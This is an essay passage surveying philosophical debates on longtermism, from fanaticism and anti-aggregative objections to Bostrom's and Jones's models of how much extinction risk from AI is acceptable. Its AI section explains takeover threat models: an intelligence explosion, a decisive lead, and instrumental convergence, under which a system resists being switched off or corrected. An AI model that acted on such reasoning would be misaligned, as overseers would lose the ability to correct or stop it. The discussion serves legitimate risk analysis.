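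This result is as much a problem for critics of longtermism as for its supporters. Someone who gives up on AI work because its consequences are too uncertain can't simply go back to supporting bednets, whose far-future consequences are also uncertain. She would need a reason to ignore the far future altogether.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI safety work aims directly at making AI safer, and that it would be too pessimistic to think it at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. They also test how low the estimates would have to be for bednets to save more lives. If the risk of an AI catastrophe were only 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk, then with 10<sup>14</sup> lives at stake each $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than bednets save. They find such low figures unreasonable as a best estimate, and don't think a reasonable set of probabilities would include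 them. But they are less sure about the set, and they name the treatment of cluelessness as one of the weakest points in their case. Their test also considers only whether the benefit is too small, so anyone whose set includes a serious chance that AI work does harm needs a different answer.

Another worry is that we may be missing the considerations that matter most. A longtermist in the Middle Ages would not have known what science could achieve, and might have tried to help the future by spreading Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill suggest adding a possibility to the calculation, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", and acting on the best estimate we have. This lets us keep the method, but we still have to decide whether the unknown possibilities make a project look better or worse.

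Many people also avoid options whose probabilities are uncertain. They would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, and donating bednets is like betting on the first urn. Greaves and MacAskill consider this preference irrational. They add that an altruist should care about how uncertain the state of the world is, not how uncertain her own contribution is. We already don't know how likely extinction is, and preparing for pandemics doesn't obviously make that uncertainty worse.

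### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Even a donor who trusts her probabilities may not want to act on them. Suppose she can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But if she takes it, she will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people she could have saved will die. A fanatic would take such a gamble however small the chance, provided it could save enough lives.

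Rejecting fanaticism is difficult. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years, but its chance of working is below 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>, and you die that night.

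Each trade looked like an improvement, but the final ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles has one of three unwelcome implications.

A *reckless* theory implies that one should accept the final ticket. On such a theory, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Maximising expected value has this result if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Reckless theories also tend to rank any chance of an infinite reward above every guaranteed finite one. A donor who followed such a theory might have to stop funding both bednets and AI safety, and instead fund a project with a tiny chance of bringing about eternal bliss.

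A *timid* theory rejects one of the trades. At some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. This would make sense if the value of happy years had an upper limit and you were already close to it. But a limit is harder to believe in for other goods, and harder still for evils. A limit on evils would mean that once enough people were being tortured, torturing a trillion more would make the world hardly any worse.

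Timid theories can also make our choices depend on events we can't affect. If the total value of the world has an upper limit, the value of saving a life today depends on how close the world is to it. We might then need to know how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt before deciding whether to fund a hospital.

The remaining option is to deny that "better than" is *transitive*. Each ticket can then be better than the one before, although the last is not better than the first. But someone with such preferences might pay a small fee for each trade and then pay again to get her first ticket back, which would leave her with the same ticket and less money.

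Hayden Wilkinson concludes in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) that fanaticism is easier to accept than the alternatives. He argues that people who reject it must either let distant events affect their choices, as in the Egyptian example, or ignore those events. If they ignore them, they will sometimes make a choice that they know they would reject if they learned the facts about those events, whatever those facts were.

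*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, treats decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge, and argues that we can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This avoids having to choose between the three conclusions, but it gives donors no rule for deciding when the numbers are too big to use.

### Why a single donor faces a harder problem

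Greaves and MacAskill think a society can prioritise the far future without being fanatical. People wear helmets and seat belts to reduce risks of around one in a million, about the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, ten times the probability that leads people to wear helmets and seat belts.

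A donor who gives $10,000 provides a hundred-thousandth of that sum, so her chance of making the difference is 1 in 10 billion. We rarely act on such odds. Greaves and MacAskill suggest one possible exception, wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about 1 in a billion, but they doubt that people wear seat belts because of that reduction.

It would be strange, though, if the right decision depended on how many people split the cost. If 100,000 donors each ignored their own tiny chance of making a difference, together they would give up the 1 in 100,000 chance that a government ought to take. A donor who sees her gift as part of this joint effort has a reason to contribute, even though her own money will almost certainly make no difference.

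A society can also face tiny probabilities if the case depends on a vast future. If Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate rests on a one-in-a-billion chance that people fill the Solar System, the chance that $1 billion of AI work both prevents a catastrophe and leads to such a future is only 1 in 100 trillion. The comparison with seat belts therefore works best for people who think a large future is reasonably likely.

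Tarsney has developed a view that sometimes allows us to ignore small probabilities. He thinks even this view probably still requires us to prioritise reducing existential risk when doing so maximises expected value. But he regards such choices as borderline, and says other reasonable probability estimates could lead to the opposite conclusion.

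## From what would be best to what we ought to do

Even if work on the far future would do the most good, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to do it. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs, but most people think that would be wrong. Philosophers call this kind of limit a *side-constraint*. A nurse could do more good by giving her savings to charity than by buying a piano, yet most people think she may buy the piano. This freedom to favour one's own life is a *personal prerogative*. Utilitarians reject both, so they think we always ought to choose the best option. Everyone else needs a further argument to get from the axiological version of strong longtermism to the deontic one.

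### The argument from high stakes

Greaves and MacAskill offer what they call the *stakes-sensitivity argument*:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint applies and any personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions that people face today meet all of these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

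If the axiological version is also true, the near-best options are those that do the most for the far future, and the deontic version follows.

Premise 1 requires only moderate sensitivity to stakes. Kant held that one should not lie even to save a friend's life, and people object that he ignored how much could depend on the lie. Many people think that citizens may have to give up luxuries, life with their families and even their safety in wartime. Someone who accepts the premise can still believe in absolute limits, for example that torture is always wrong or that a parent may always save her own child.

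For premise 2, Greaves and MacAskill rely on their estimates of 10<sup>18</sup> or more future lives to show that the stakes are high. They think the other conditions clearly hold when someone is choosing a career, or choosing a charity after deciding how much to give. A donor who moves £1,000 from one charity to another makes no extra sacrifice and violates nobody's rights. Greaves and MacAskill are less sure about how much a person should give in total and how much a society should spend on the far future.

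### Whether high stakes always create a duty

Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that a lot of value can be at stake without creating a duty. He uses an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Electrical equipment has trapped Jones in a television station's transmitter room, where he is getting painful shocks. We can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match for an hour. Many people think we ought to rescue him however many viewers are watching.

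This is hard to explain by saying that no amount of enjoyment is worth more than sparing Jones. It would be better to spare a large number of people a slightly milder pain than to spare Jones, and better still to spare a larger number something milder again. Repeating this step eventually takes us to football fans who are annoyed at missing the match. If "better than" is transitive, as is plausible, then letting enough of them watch is better than rescuing Jones.

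The same steps don't show that we ought to leave him there, because "ought to choose this rather than that" is not transitive. Many people think we ought to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person rather than five. They also think we ought to let it kill the five rather than push someone in front of it, which would stop the train but leave her with a life barely worth living. But if she is also the person the diverted train would kill, pushing her is better than diverting the train, since she survives.

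Premise 1 covers the case of Jones, because leaving him where he is violates no side-constraint against harming people. But Greaves and MacAskill could limit the premise to benefits of roughly similar size. Mogensen doesn't think the example settles the matter for longtermism, and his main objection comes from the non-identity problem.

Rhys Southan's summary of the paper gives a simple version. Hiroko will be equally content whether or not she has a child. It seems permissible for her to have a mildly happy child rather than none, and to have no child rather than a gloriously happy one. If so, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to have the mildly happy child when she could instead have a different, gloriously happy one. Having the gloriously happy child would make the world better, but nobody is worse off if she chooses otherwise.

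This doesn't prove that Hiroko may choose the mildly happy child, because permissions aren't transitive either. You may miss a promised lunch with a friend to save a stranger at great risk to yourself, and you may play video games rather than take that risk, but you may not miss the lunch to play video games. Mogensen explains this with Joshua Gert's distinction between a reason's *justifying strength* and its *requiring strength*. The chance to save the stranger has great justifying strength, since it can excuse missing the lunch, but little requiring strength, since you may decline to take the risk. Mogensen suggests that the happiness of additional people gives us reasons that can justify an act but never require it. To respect the asymmetry, he adds that misery can still require us to act.

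Greaves and MacAskill could answer that Hiroko's choice involves far less value than the future of humanity. Mogensen replies that if she may choose the less happy child once, she may do so repeatedly, until the lost value is as large as we like. This step is open to doubt. A person may turn down any single request for charity, but it doesn't follow that she may turn down every request she gets.

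If Mogensen is right, whether we have a duty to prevent a tyranny depends on how bad it would be. If future people would have lives worth living under it, as in the earlier example, preventing it would be better, but we would not owe it to them. We would have a duty to prevent a tyranny that made people's lives worse than not existing. We could also have a duty to prevent extinction for the sake of people alive today, but not for the sake of the happy people who might come later.

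Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would also excuse governments from fighting climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change which people are born. The reply has force, but Mogensen's view would not excuse governments completely. Many of today's children will live through decades of warming, and warming could make some later lives not worth living. But the view can't support a duty to give the people of 2300 good lives rather than merely tolerable ones. Anyone sure that we have such a duty has a reason to reject the view.

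### Whether tiny benefits can outweigh a large claim

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, thinks Mogensen dismisses the problem of Jones too quickly. On *non-aggregative* views, we should always meet the strongest individual claim, and weaker claims can never add up to outweigh it. On *partially aggregative* views, we may add up claims only if they are similar enough in strength. Ten people who would each lose a leg might outweigh one who would die, but no number of people with headaches could.

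In one of Heikkinen's examples, Lisa has $1 million for medical treatment. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over hundreds of years. Adding up the benefits favours the foundation, but she should save the life on both non-aggregative and partially aggregative views.

Real longtermist projects aim at much more than curing minor ailments, but they offer each future person only a tiny chance of benefiting. To show why chances matter, Heikkinen adapts a case from Frick. A million children will die without a vaccine. One vaccine would fail to protect 10,000 of them, and nobody can tell in advance which. Another would protect everyone except 10,000 children with a known gene, whom it would kill. Either way 10,000 die, yet the first vaccine seems clearly better. We can explain this if the strength of a person's claim depends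 on their chances beforehand, since with the first vaccine no child has more than a 1% risk of dying, while with the second some face certain death.

But if chances determine the strength of claims, a one-in-a-million chance of a good life gives someone only a weak claim. Heikkinen imagines a donor, Sarah, who can give $1 million either to about a thousand very poor households or to research on AI safety. He thinks the most plausible anti-aggregative views favour the households, even if the research has a higher expected value.

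Greaves and MacAskill answer with cases in which tiny benefits to each person do seem to create a duty. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make almost no difference to any particular person, as could someone deciding whether to vote or reduce her carbon footprint. Yet in at least some of these cases the person ought to act, and the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall.

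Heikkinen replies that this works only against the view that small benefits never count. On a partially aggregative view, you may well have to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their cases involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, so their examples don't settle a choice between the far future and people in need now.

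The objection is weaker in practice than in Sarah's case. Bednets also reduce each child's risk of dying only slightly, and nobody knows which children they will save. As Mogensen points out, if known victims always came first, we would have to save one dying patient rather than vaccinate billions of people. To avoid this result, Heikkinen follows Frick in adopting a mixed view, on which the strongest individual claim is only part of what makes an act right. He therefore has to assume that Sarah's AI donation is better in expectation, but not overwhelmingly better. Strong longtermists usually claim a much larger advantage. Heikkinen thinks they should argue against anti-aggregative views, because accommodating those views would mean giving up most work on extinction risk.

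### How much we can be asked to give up

Strong longtermism might also require too much. If each pound does much more good when spent on the far future than on ourselves, we may have to give up nearly everything beyond what we need to survive and keep working. Greaves and MacAskill point out that any demanding theory of our duties to the global poor faces the same problem. They add that even if morality limits how much we must sacrifice, rich societies are nowhere near that limit.

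This shows that we should do more, but not that the deontic version holds for how much we give. If someone can be required to give at most 10% of her income, and the near-best options would take half, she has no duty to choose any of them. The deontic version is safer when the size of the sacrifice is already fixed, as when a donor chooses between charities.

### Neglect and atrocity

Giving to one charity rather than another still has victims if the money would otherwise have saved lives. In Setiya's example, a utilitarian lets a million people die to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. Mogensen's view doesn't require this choice but might permit it, because the welfare of future people could have enough justifying strength to excuse us from some duties to people alive now. As Southan points out, someone who does nothing for the future has no such excuse for neglecting people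 alive today.

Other critics, including the philosopher Émile Torres, fear that longtermist reasoning could justify atrocities. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* accuses Torres of quoting selectively, because Torres quotes Bostrom as making existential risk our top priority but leaves out the words "[f]or standard utilitarians". Bostrom was working out what utilitarianism implies, and he isn't a utilitarian himself. That is a fair defence of Bostrom, but it leaves open what a utilitarian longtermist would be willing to do.

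Greaves and MacAskill consider whether the French Revolution's good long-term effects, if it had them, would justify the guillotine. They think not, because constraints against killing may be absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good. France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. Utilitarians have to rely on the second reason, because they can't appeal to side-constraints as limits in their own right. That reason gives less protection, since a revolutionary who is convinced she is saving the future may not look very hard for a peaceful alternative.

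### Minimal and expansive longtermism

How much longtermism would change our lives depends on how widely it applies. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal and an expansive form, which differ in three ways:

| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to improve the far future | Perhaps only reducing existential risks from technology | Many different kinds of project |
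| Decisions it applies to | Some policies, large donations and career choices | Nearly every decision |
| Resources it calls for | Perhaps less than 2% of world GDP | Perhaps more than 50% of world GDP |

They think the standard argument supports only the minimal form. A transport minister, for instance, can't send the bus budget to AI researchers.

Supporters of the expansive form can answer that small choices have indirect effects. A cheaper breakfast leaves more money to save, which slightly raises economic growth, and growth may affect humanity's prospects. If 10<sup>30</sup> lives are at stake, even this effect could matter more than how the breakfast tastes. Greaves and Tarsney find such reasoning suggestive but inconclusive. Nobody knows whether money spent on reducing existential risk does a hundred times as much good as money spent on bednets, or more than ten billion times as much.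 Nor does anyone know how much of that advantage remains when a choice affects the far future so indirectly.

The right amount to spend on existential risk depends on how quickly the benefits of extra spending fall. Greaves and Tarsney assume that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of value, so an extra dollar does half as much good once spending has doubled. They assume the same about consumption. Their starting point for existential risk spending is 0.001% of world GDP. If an extra dollar spent on existential risk now does 10 times as much good as giving it to someone who lives on $500 a year, the best level is about 0.25% of world GDP. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%, which would leave each person around $3,570 a year. Greaves and Tarsney say that longtermists disagree about which ratio is closer to the truth.

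Even a very large shift of resources need not make life grim. Greaves and Tarsney describe a world in which most people work on preventing extinction, eat rice and beans, and have little healthcare or entertainment. They think a world with good government, education and prosperity is more likely to be best for the far future, because people in the grim world would burn out or rebel. If the grim world were best, they would question the duty to maximise value before they questioned that it was best. But they think we would still have reason to move some way towards it.

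### What governments can justify without longtermism

Governments can justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes without settling any of these disputes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times her chance of dying in a car accident.

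Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value the benefit as follows:

- The cut would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
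- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today.

The package therefore passes the test even if people in other countries and future generations are given no weight. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

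The weakest number is the cut in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. On the cautious assumptions, the package's benefits to Americans alive today no longer cover its cost if it cuts risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points. The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it can rest on experience. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect their measures to cost less than that and achieve more.

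They also argue that governments should not go much further. A policy based on the full value of future generations could require sealed underground colonies, paid for by cutting pensions and medical care, and voters would reject it. They think the extra spending would achieve little anyway, because precautions overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would remove half a percentage point of risk. If early detection then halved the second, it would remove only a quarter of a point.

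A strong longtermist who expects 10<sup>24</sup> future lives can object that removing even a tiny remaining risk is worth a great deal. Shulman and Thornley answer that longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and should try to change those preferences by persuasion. If Americans became willing to pay an average of $5 a year to help humanity recover from a catastrophe, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges for survivors.

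## Why superintelligence is pictured as utopia or extinction

People who expect superintelligence to bring either a near-best future or human extinction usually reason that it would be powerful enough to decide what happens to humanity, so the result would depend almost entirely on its goals. They think it could solve most of our remaining problems if it shared our aims, but would have little reason to keep us alive if it didn't.

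Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American AI researchers, defend the extinction view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train AI systems rather than design them, so nobody can choose exactly what goals a system will have. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom reports that they regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. They call for an indefinite global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Yet Bostrom thinks they would like humanity to build superintelligence after a very long delay, with help from people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence.

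### How one system could gain control

The British statistician I. J. Good described runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He hoped for a good result and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it.

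Good's reasoning doesn't settle how fast AI would improve. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fit into two years. If each takes twice as long as the last because the easy improvements come first, the tenth takes 512 years. Yudkowsky, who expects an explosion, has called the study of these growth rates an open problem.

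The speed of the transition to superintelligence affects whether one system can get far ahead of the others. In an early essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom suggested that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and that the resulting system might become unstoppably powerful. A developer with a three-month lead would then have a superintelligence while its rivals still had human-level systems, but the same lead would matter little if the step took ten years. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that nobody could say which developer was ahead, and that any lead amounted to a few months.

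If one system won control, its goals alone would shape the future. Several systems of similar strength might have to compromise, with each other or with us, and the result could easily be neither utopia nor extinction.

### Why most goals would be dangerous

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues against relying on a sufficiently intelligent system to see for itself that it should treat people well. His *orthogonality thesis* holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a chess program can beat every grandmaster without developing any sympathy for them. Chess programs also win without being conscious, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use them to argue that an unconscious machine could reshape the world to fit its preferences.

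The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, not about which goals training will produce, so developers who try to build a kind system might succeed.

Bostrom's companion claim, which he developed further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. A system built to prove theorems and one built to make paperclips could both use more computers, energy and raw materials. Being switched off or given a new goal would hinder either system in achieving its original goal. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, concluded that AI is more likely to endanger people through indifference than malice. Humans need scarce resources to survive, and an AI system could use those resources for something else.

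This reasoning is strongest for a system whose goal can always be pursued further, and weaker for one that has a modest task or whose goals also cover how it gets its results.

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that we shouldn't expect a system whose goals are 95% right to produce a future 95% as good as the best. He imagines a mind with almost all human values except our dislike of repetition. It finds the best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind values the feeling of making a discovery or finding love, but doesn't care whether the discovery or the lover is real. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so there is nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky compares a nearly correct set of goals to a phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

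Yudkowsky would welcome a future unlike the present, even a galaxy of strange beings whose life stories we could never understand. But he thinks this will happen only if the future is shaped by something that has inherited the human values that make such a galaxy worth wanting.

*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. Yudkowsky's examples all remove one value completely, whereas people who disagree usually give different weights to the same values. You might be quite happy in a world run by a close friend whose priorities differ slightly from yours. People could also restore values that a system's designers had left out, if the system accepted correction or gave weight to letting people run their own lives. Yudkowsky's side can answer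 that a system with the wrong goals would resist correction, because it would achieve less of those goals if people changed them.

The pessimistic case therefore has five steps: an intelligence explosion, a decisive lead, goals that differ from ours, a drive for resources, and the loss of nearly all value through a small error. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give only a 59% chance to all five being true. To be 95% sure of all five, she would need to give each about 99%. But extinction doesn't require every step. Several competing systems that didn't care about people could also use up the land and energy we need, without an intelligence explosion or a decisive lead.

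### What a system with the right goals could do

The optimistic half relies on the same power. Bostrom's 2026 paper describes a superintelligence that shares our aims and cures every disease, regrows neurons lost to Alzheimer's and makes old people physically young again. About 170,000 people now die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. Bostrom also expects such a system to help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. If he is right, superintelligence could end the period of high risk that Thorstad doubts will end soon, and a good future would then be likely to last.

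Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has similar hopes. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes Amodei's vision of "a country of geniuses in a data center" that fits a century of scientific progress into a decade. But Amodei's later essay on the risks also covers misuse, concentration of power and disruption to the labour market, none of which has to end in utopia or extinction.

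A system that can cure everyone won't necessarily do so. Whoever controls it has to want that, and "our aims" could mean the aims of humanity, of one government or of one company's owners. The utopian outcome requires a system that is obedient or well-meaning, and that serves more than a few people.

### Four claims behind the word "binary"

People who call the future of AI binary may be making any of four claims:

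- Outcomes will in fact cluster at two poles, and a middling future is unlikely.
- Anything well short of the best possible future is nearly worthless.
- Two outcomes are enough for a useful model, although reality is more varied.
- Two outcomes make for a vivid way to talk about AI, whatever the speaker expects to happen.

Someone can expect superintelligence to bring either utopia or extinction without believing that any lesser future would be nearly worthless. An engineer might expect either a wonderful civilisation or none, yet think that a civilisation half as good would be worth half as much. A philosopher might think that any of a hundred kinds of civilisation could arise, but that 99 of them would lose nearly all the value the future could have had. The philosopher has a strong reason to work on which civilisation we get, while the engineer has more reason to concentrate on survival.

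An intelligence explosion and a decisive lead support the forecast, because they would leave one set of goals in control. Yudkowsky's fragility argument supports the judgement about value as well. On his view, a galaxy full of busy machines that never enjoy anything belongs in the same category as extinction. Philosophers who defend Maxipok often rely on Dichotomy, an assumption that combines the forecast and the judgement.

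Someone can use two outcomes in a model without accepting either the forecast or the judgement. For instance, Bostrom treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event, but notes that it could be gradual and spread across the economy. A writer can also use the two outcomes just to pose a question, as Khatchadourian (2015) did by asking, in the subtitle of a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction".

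### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

The view that superintelligence will bring either utopia or extinction can support haste as well as caution. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die before long without it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too.

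In his simplest model, we either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. If we launch, either everyone dies at once or everyone lives much longer. Let *L*<sub>0</sub> be our average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, *L*<sub>1</sub> our life expectancy if the launch succeeds, and *x* the chance that it kills everyone. Launching then gives us (1 − *x*)*L*<sub>1</sub> expected years, which is more than *L*<sub>0</sub> as long as:

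*x* < 1 − *L*<sub>0</sub>/*L*<sub>1</sub>

Bostrom sets *L*<sub>0</sub> at 40 years, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and half the world's people are younger than about 30. For *L*<sub>1</sub>, he assumes medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. The threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence raised our remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good.

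Given Bostrom's assumptions, this shows only that launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%. He has warned that it would be highly misleading to read it as showing that a 97% risk is acceptable, but he headed his table of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk", which could easily give readers that idea.

The 97% depends on giving full weight to years in the distant future. Bostrom's later models include pure time preference, with 3% a year as the middle value. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the threshold for launching now rather than never falls to 44%. The threshold also varies much more from person to person. Someone with eight expected years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, and someone with 60 years left only 34%. Bostrom concludes that, in general, people who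 are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch.

The threshold also depends on there being only two outcomes. Without discounting, if there is a 50% chance that we survive the launch but live no longer than we would have anyway, the chance of extinction has to be below 49%. If there is instead a 10% chance of 1,400 years of misery, with each year as bad as a good year would be good, the chance of extinction has to be below 77%.

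Other changes matter less. Few people would take a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it, so Bostrom assumes that each additional year is worth less as life gets longer. With the figure he takes from health economics, a life twice as long is worth only about 1.7 times as much, so the coin flip is a bad bet. Without discounting, this change lowers the threshold only from 97% to 93%.

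### How long to wait

We could also delay the launch to do more safety work, which would lower the risk, but people would die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year and works out the best time to launch for people alive today. The table gives results from his formula, without discounting, for cases where launching today would carry a 20%, 50% or 80% risk of extinction.

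| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if improvement is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. The risk at which it is best to launch doesn't depend on the starting risk, because the decision at any moment depends on whether another year of safety work saves more expected life than the delay loses. If safety improves by 5% a year, it is best to launch when the chance that everyone dies is almost one in three.

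Bostrom's more detailed models drop the assumption of steady progress. He expects researchers to learn most in the weeks and months after they first have a system capable of superintelligence, when they can study the real thing and use it to help them. After about a year, progress would slow again. In these models, the best plan often includes a pause of a few months or years once the system exists, and sometimes faster development beforehand. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models a series of safety tests, where the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

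He doesn't think this settles what governments should do. A badly designed pause could push development into secret military programmes, or into countries that care less about safety. It could also require a powerful enforcement system that outlives its purpose. He thinks a leading developer that gives up some of its lead to work on safety avoids many of these dangers, but this only works if it has a lead to give up.

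### How much risk is economic growth worth?

Bostrom measures the benefits in years of life, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with what people can buy. Jones imagines an AI system that raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year of use. He made up the 1% figure to show how the trade-off works.

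The answer depends on how much people value their lives compared with extra consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. Jones calls this ratio *v*. With a 1% yearly risk, using the AI for another year means an expected loss of 1% of *v*, or 0.06 of a year's consumption. The 10% growth adds 0.10, so using it is worthwhile. As people get richer, *v* rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10. If the yearly risk were 2%, the loss would be 0.12 from the start, and they should never use the AI.

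How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which Jones measures with *γ*, the same quantity as *η* in the Ramsey formula. If *γ* is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. That takes 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If *γ* is 2, the value of an extra dollar falls to a quarter each time consumption doubles. In that case, people should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

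Jones also considers a single gamble, in which the AI either kills everyone at once or delivers its benefits. As in Bostrom's model, the highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it. When *γ* is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, however rich people become. If *γ* is 2 and we score the welfare of an average American today as 6, the ceiling is 7. If welfare would otherwise stay at 6, even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually bring people closer to the ceiling without AI, and with Jones's discount rate this halves the acceptable risk to 7%.

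| *γ* | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The last two columns show why Bostrom's thresholds are so high. Jones assumes that AI could cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In his model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so someone who would accept very little risk for wealth may accept a lot for a longer life.

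Jones finds that longtermism can either raise or lower the risk of extinction that is acceptable in exchange for AI's benefits. If AI makes people richer but doesn't help them live longer, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to over 90% in one of his examples. This is partly because he keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. With a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

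Both results compare using AI now with never using it. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* implies that, for a longtermist who can wait, waiting is better than either. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk has fallen as far as it can. Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to study waiting in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024). After correcting an error in his code in 2025, Houlden found cases in which some pause is best.

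### Objections to the gamble

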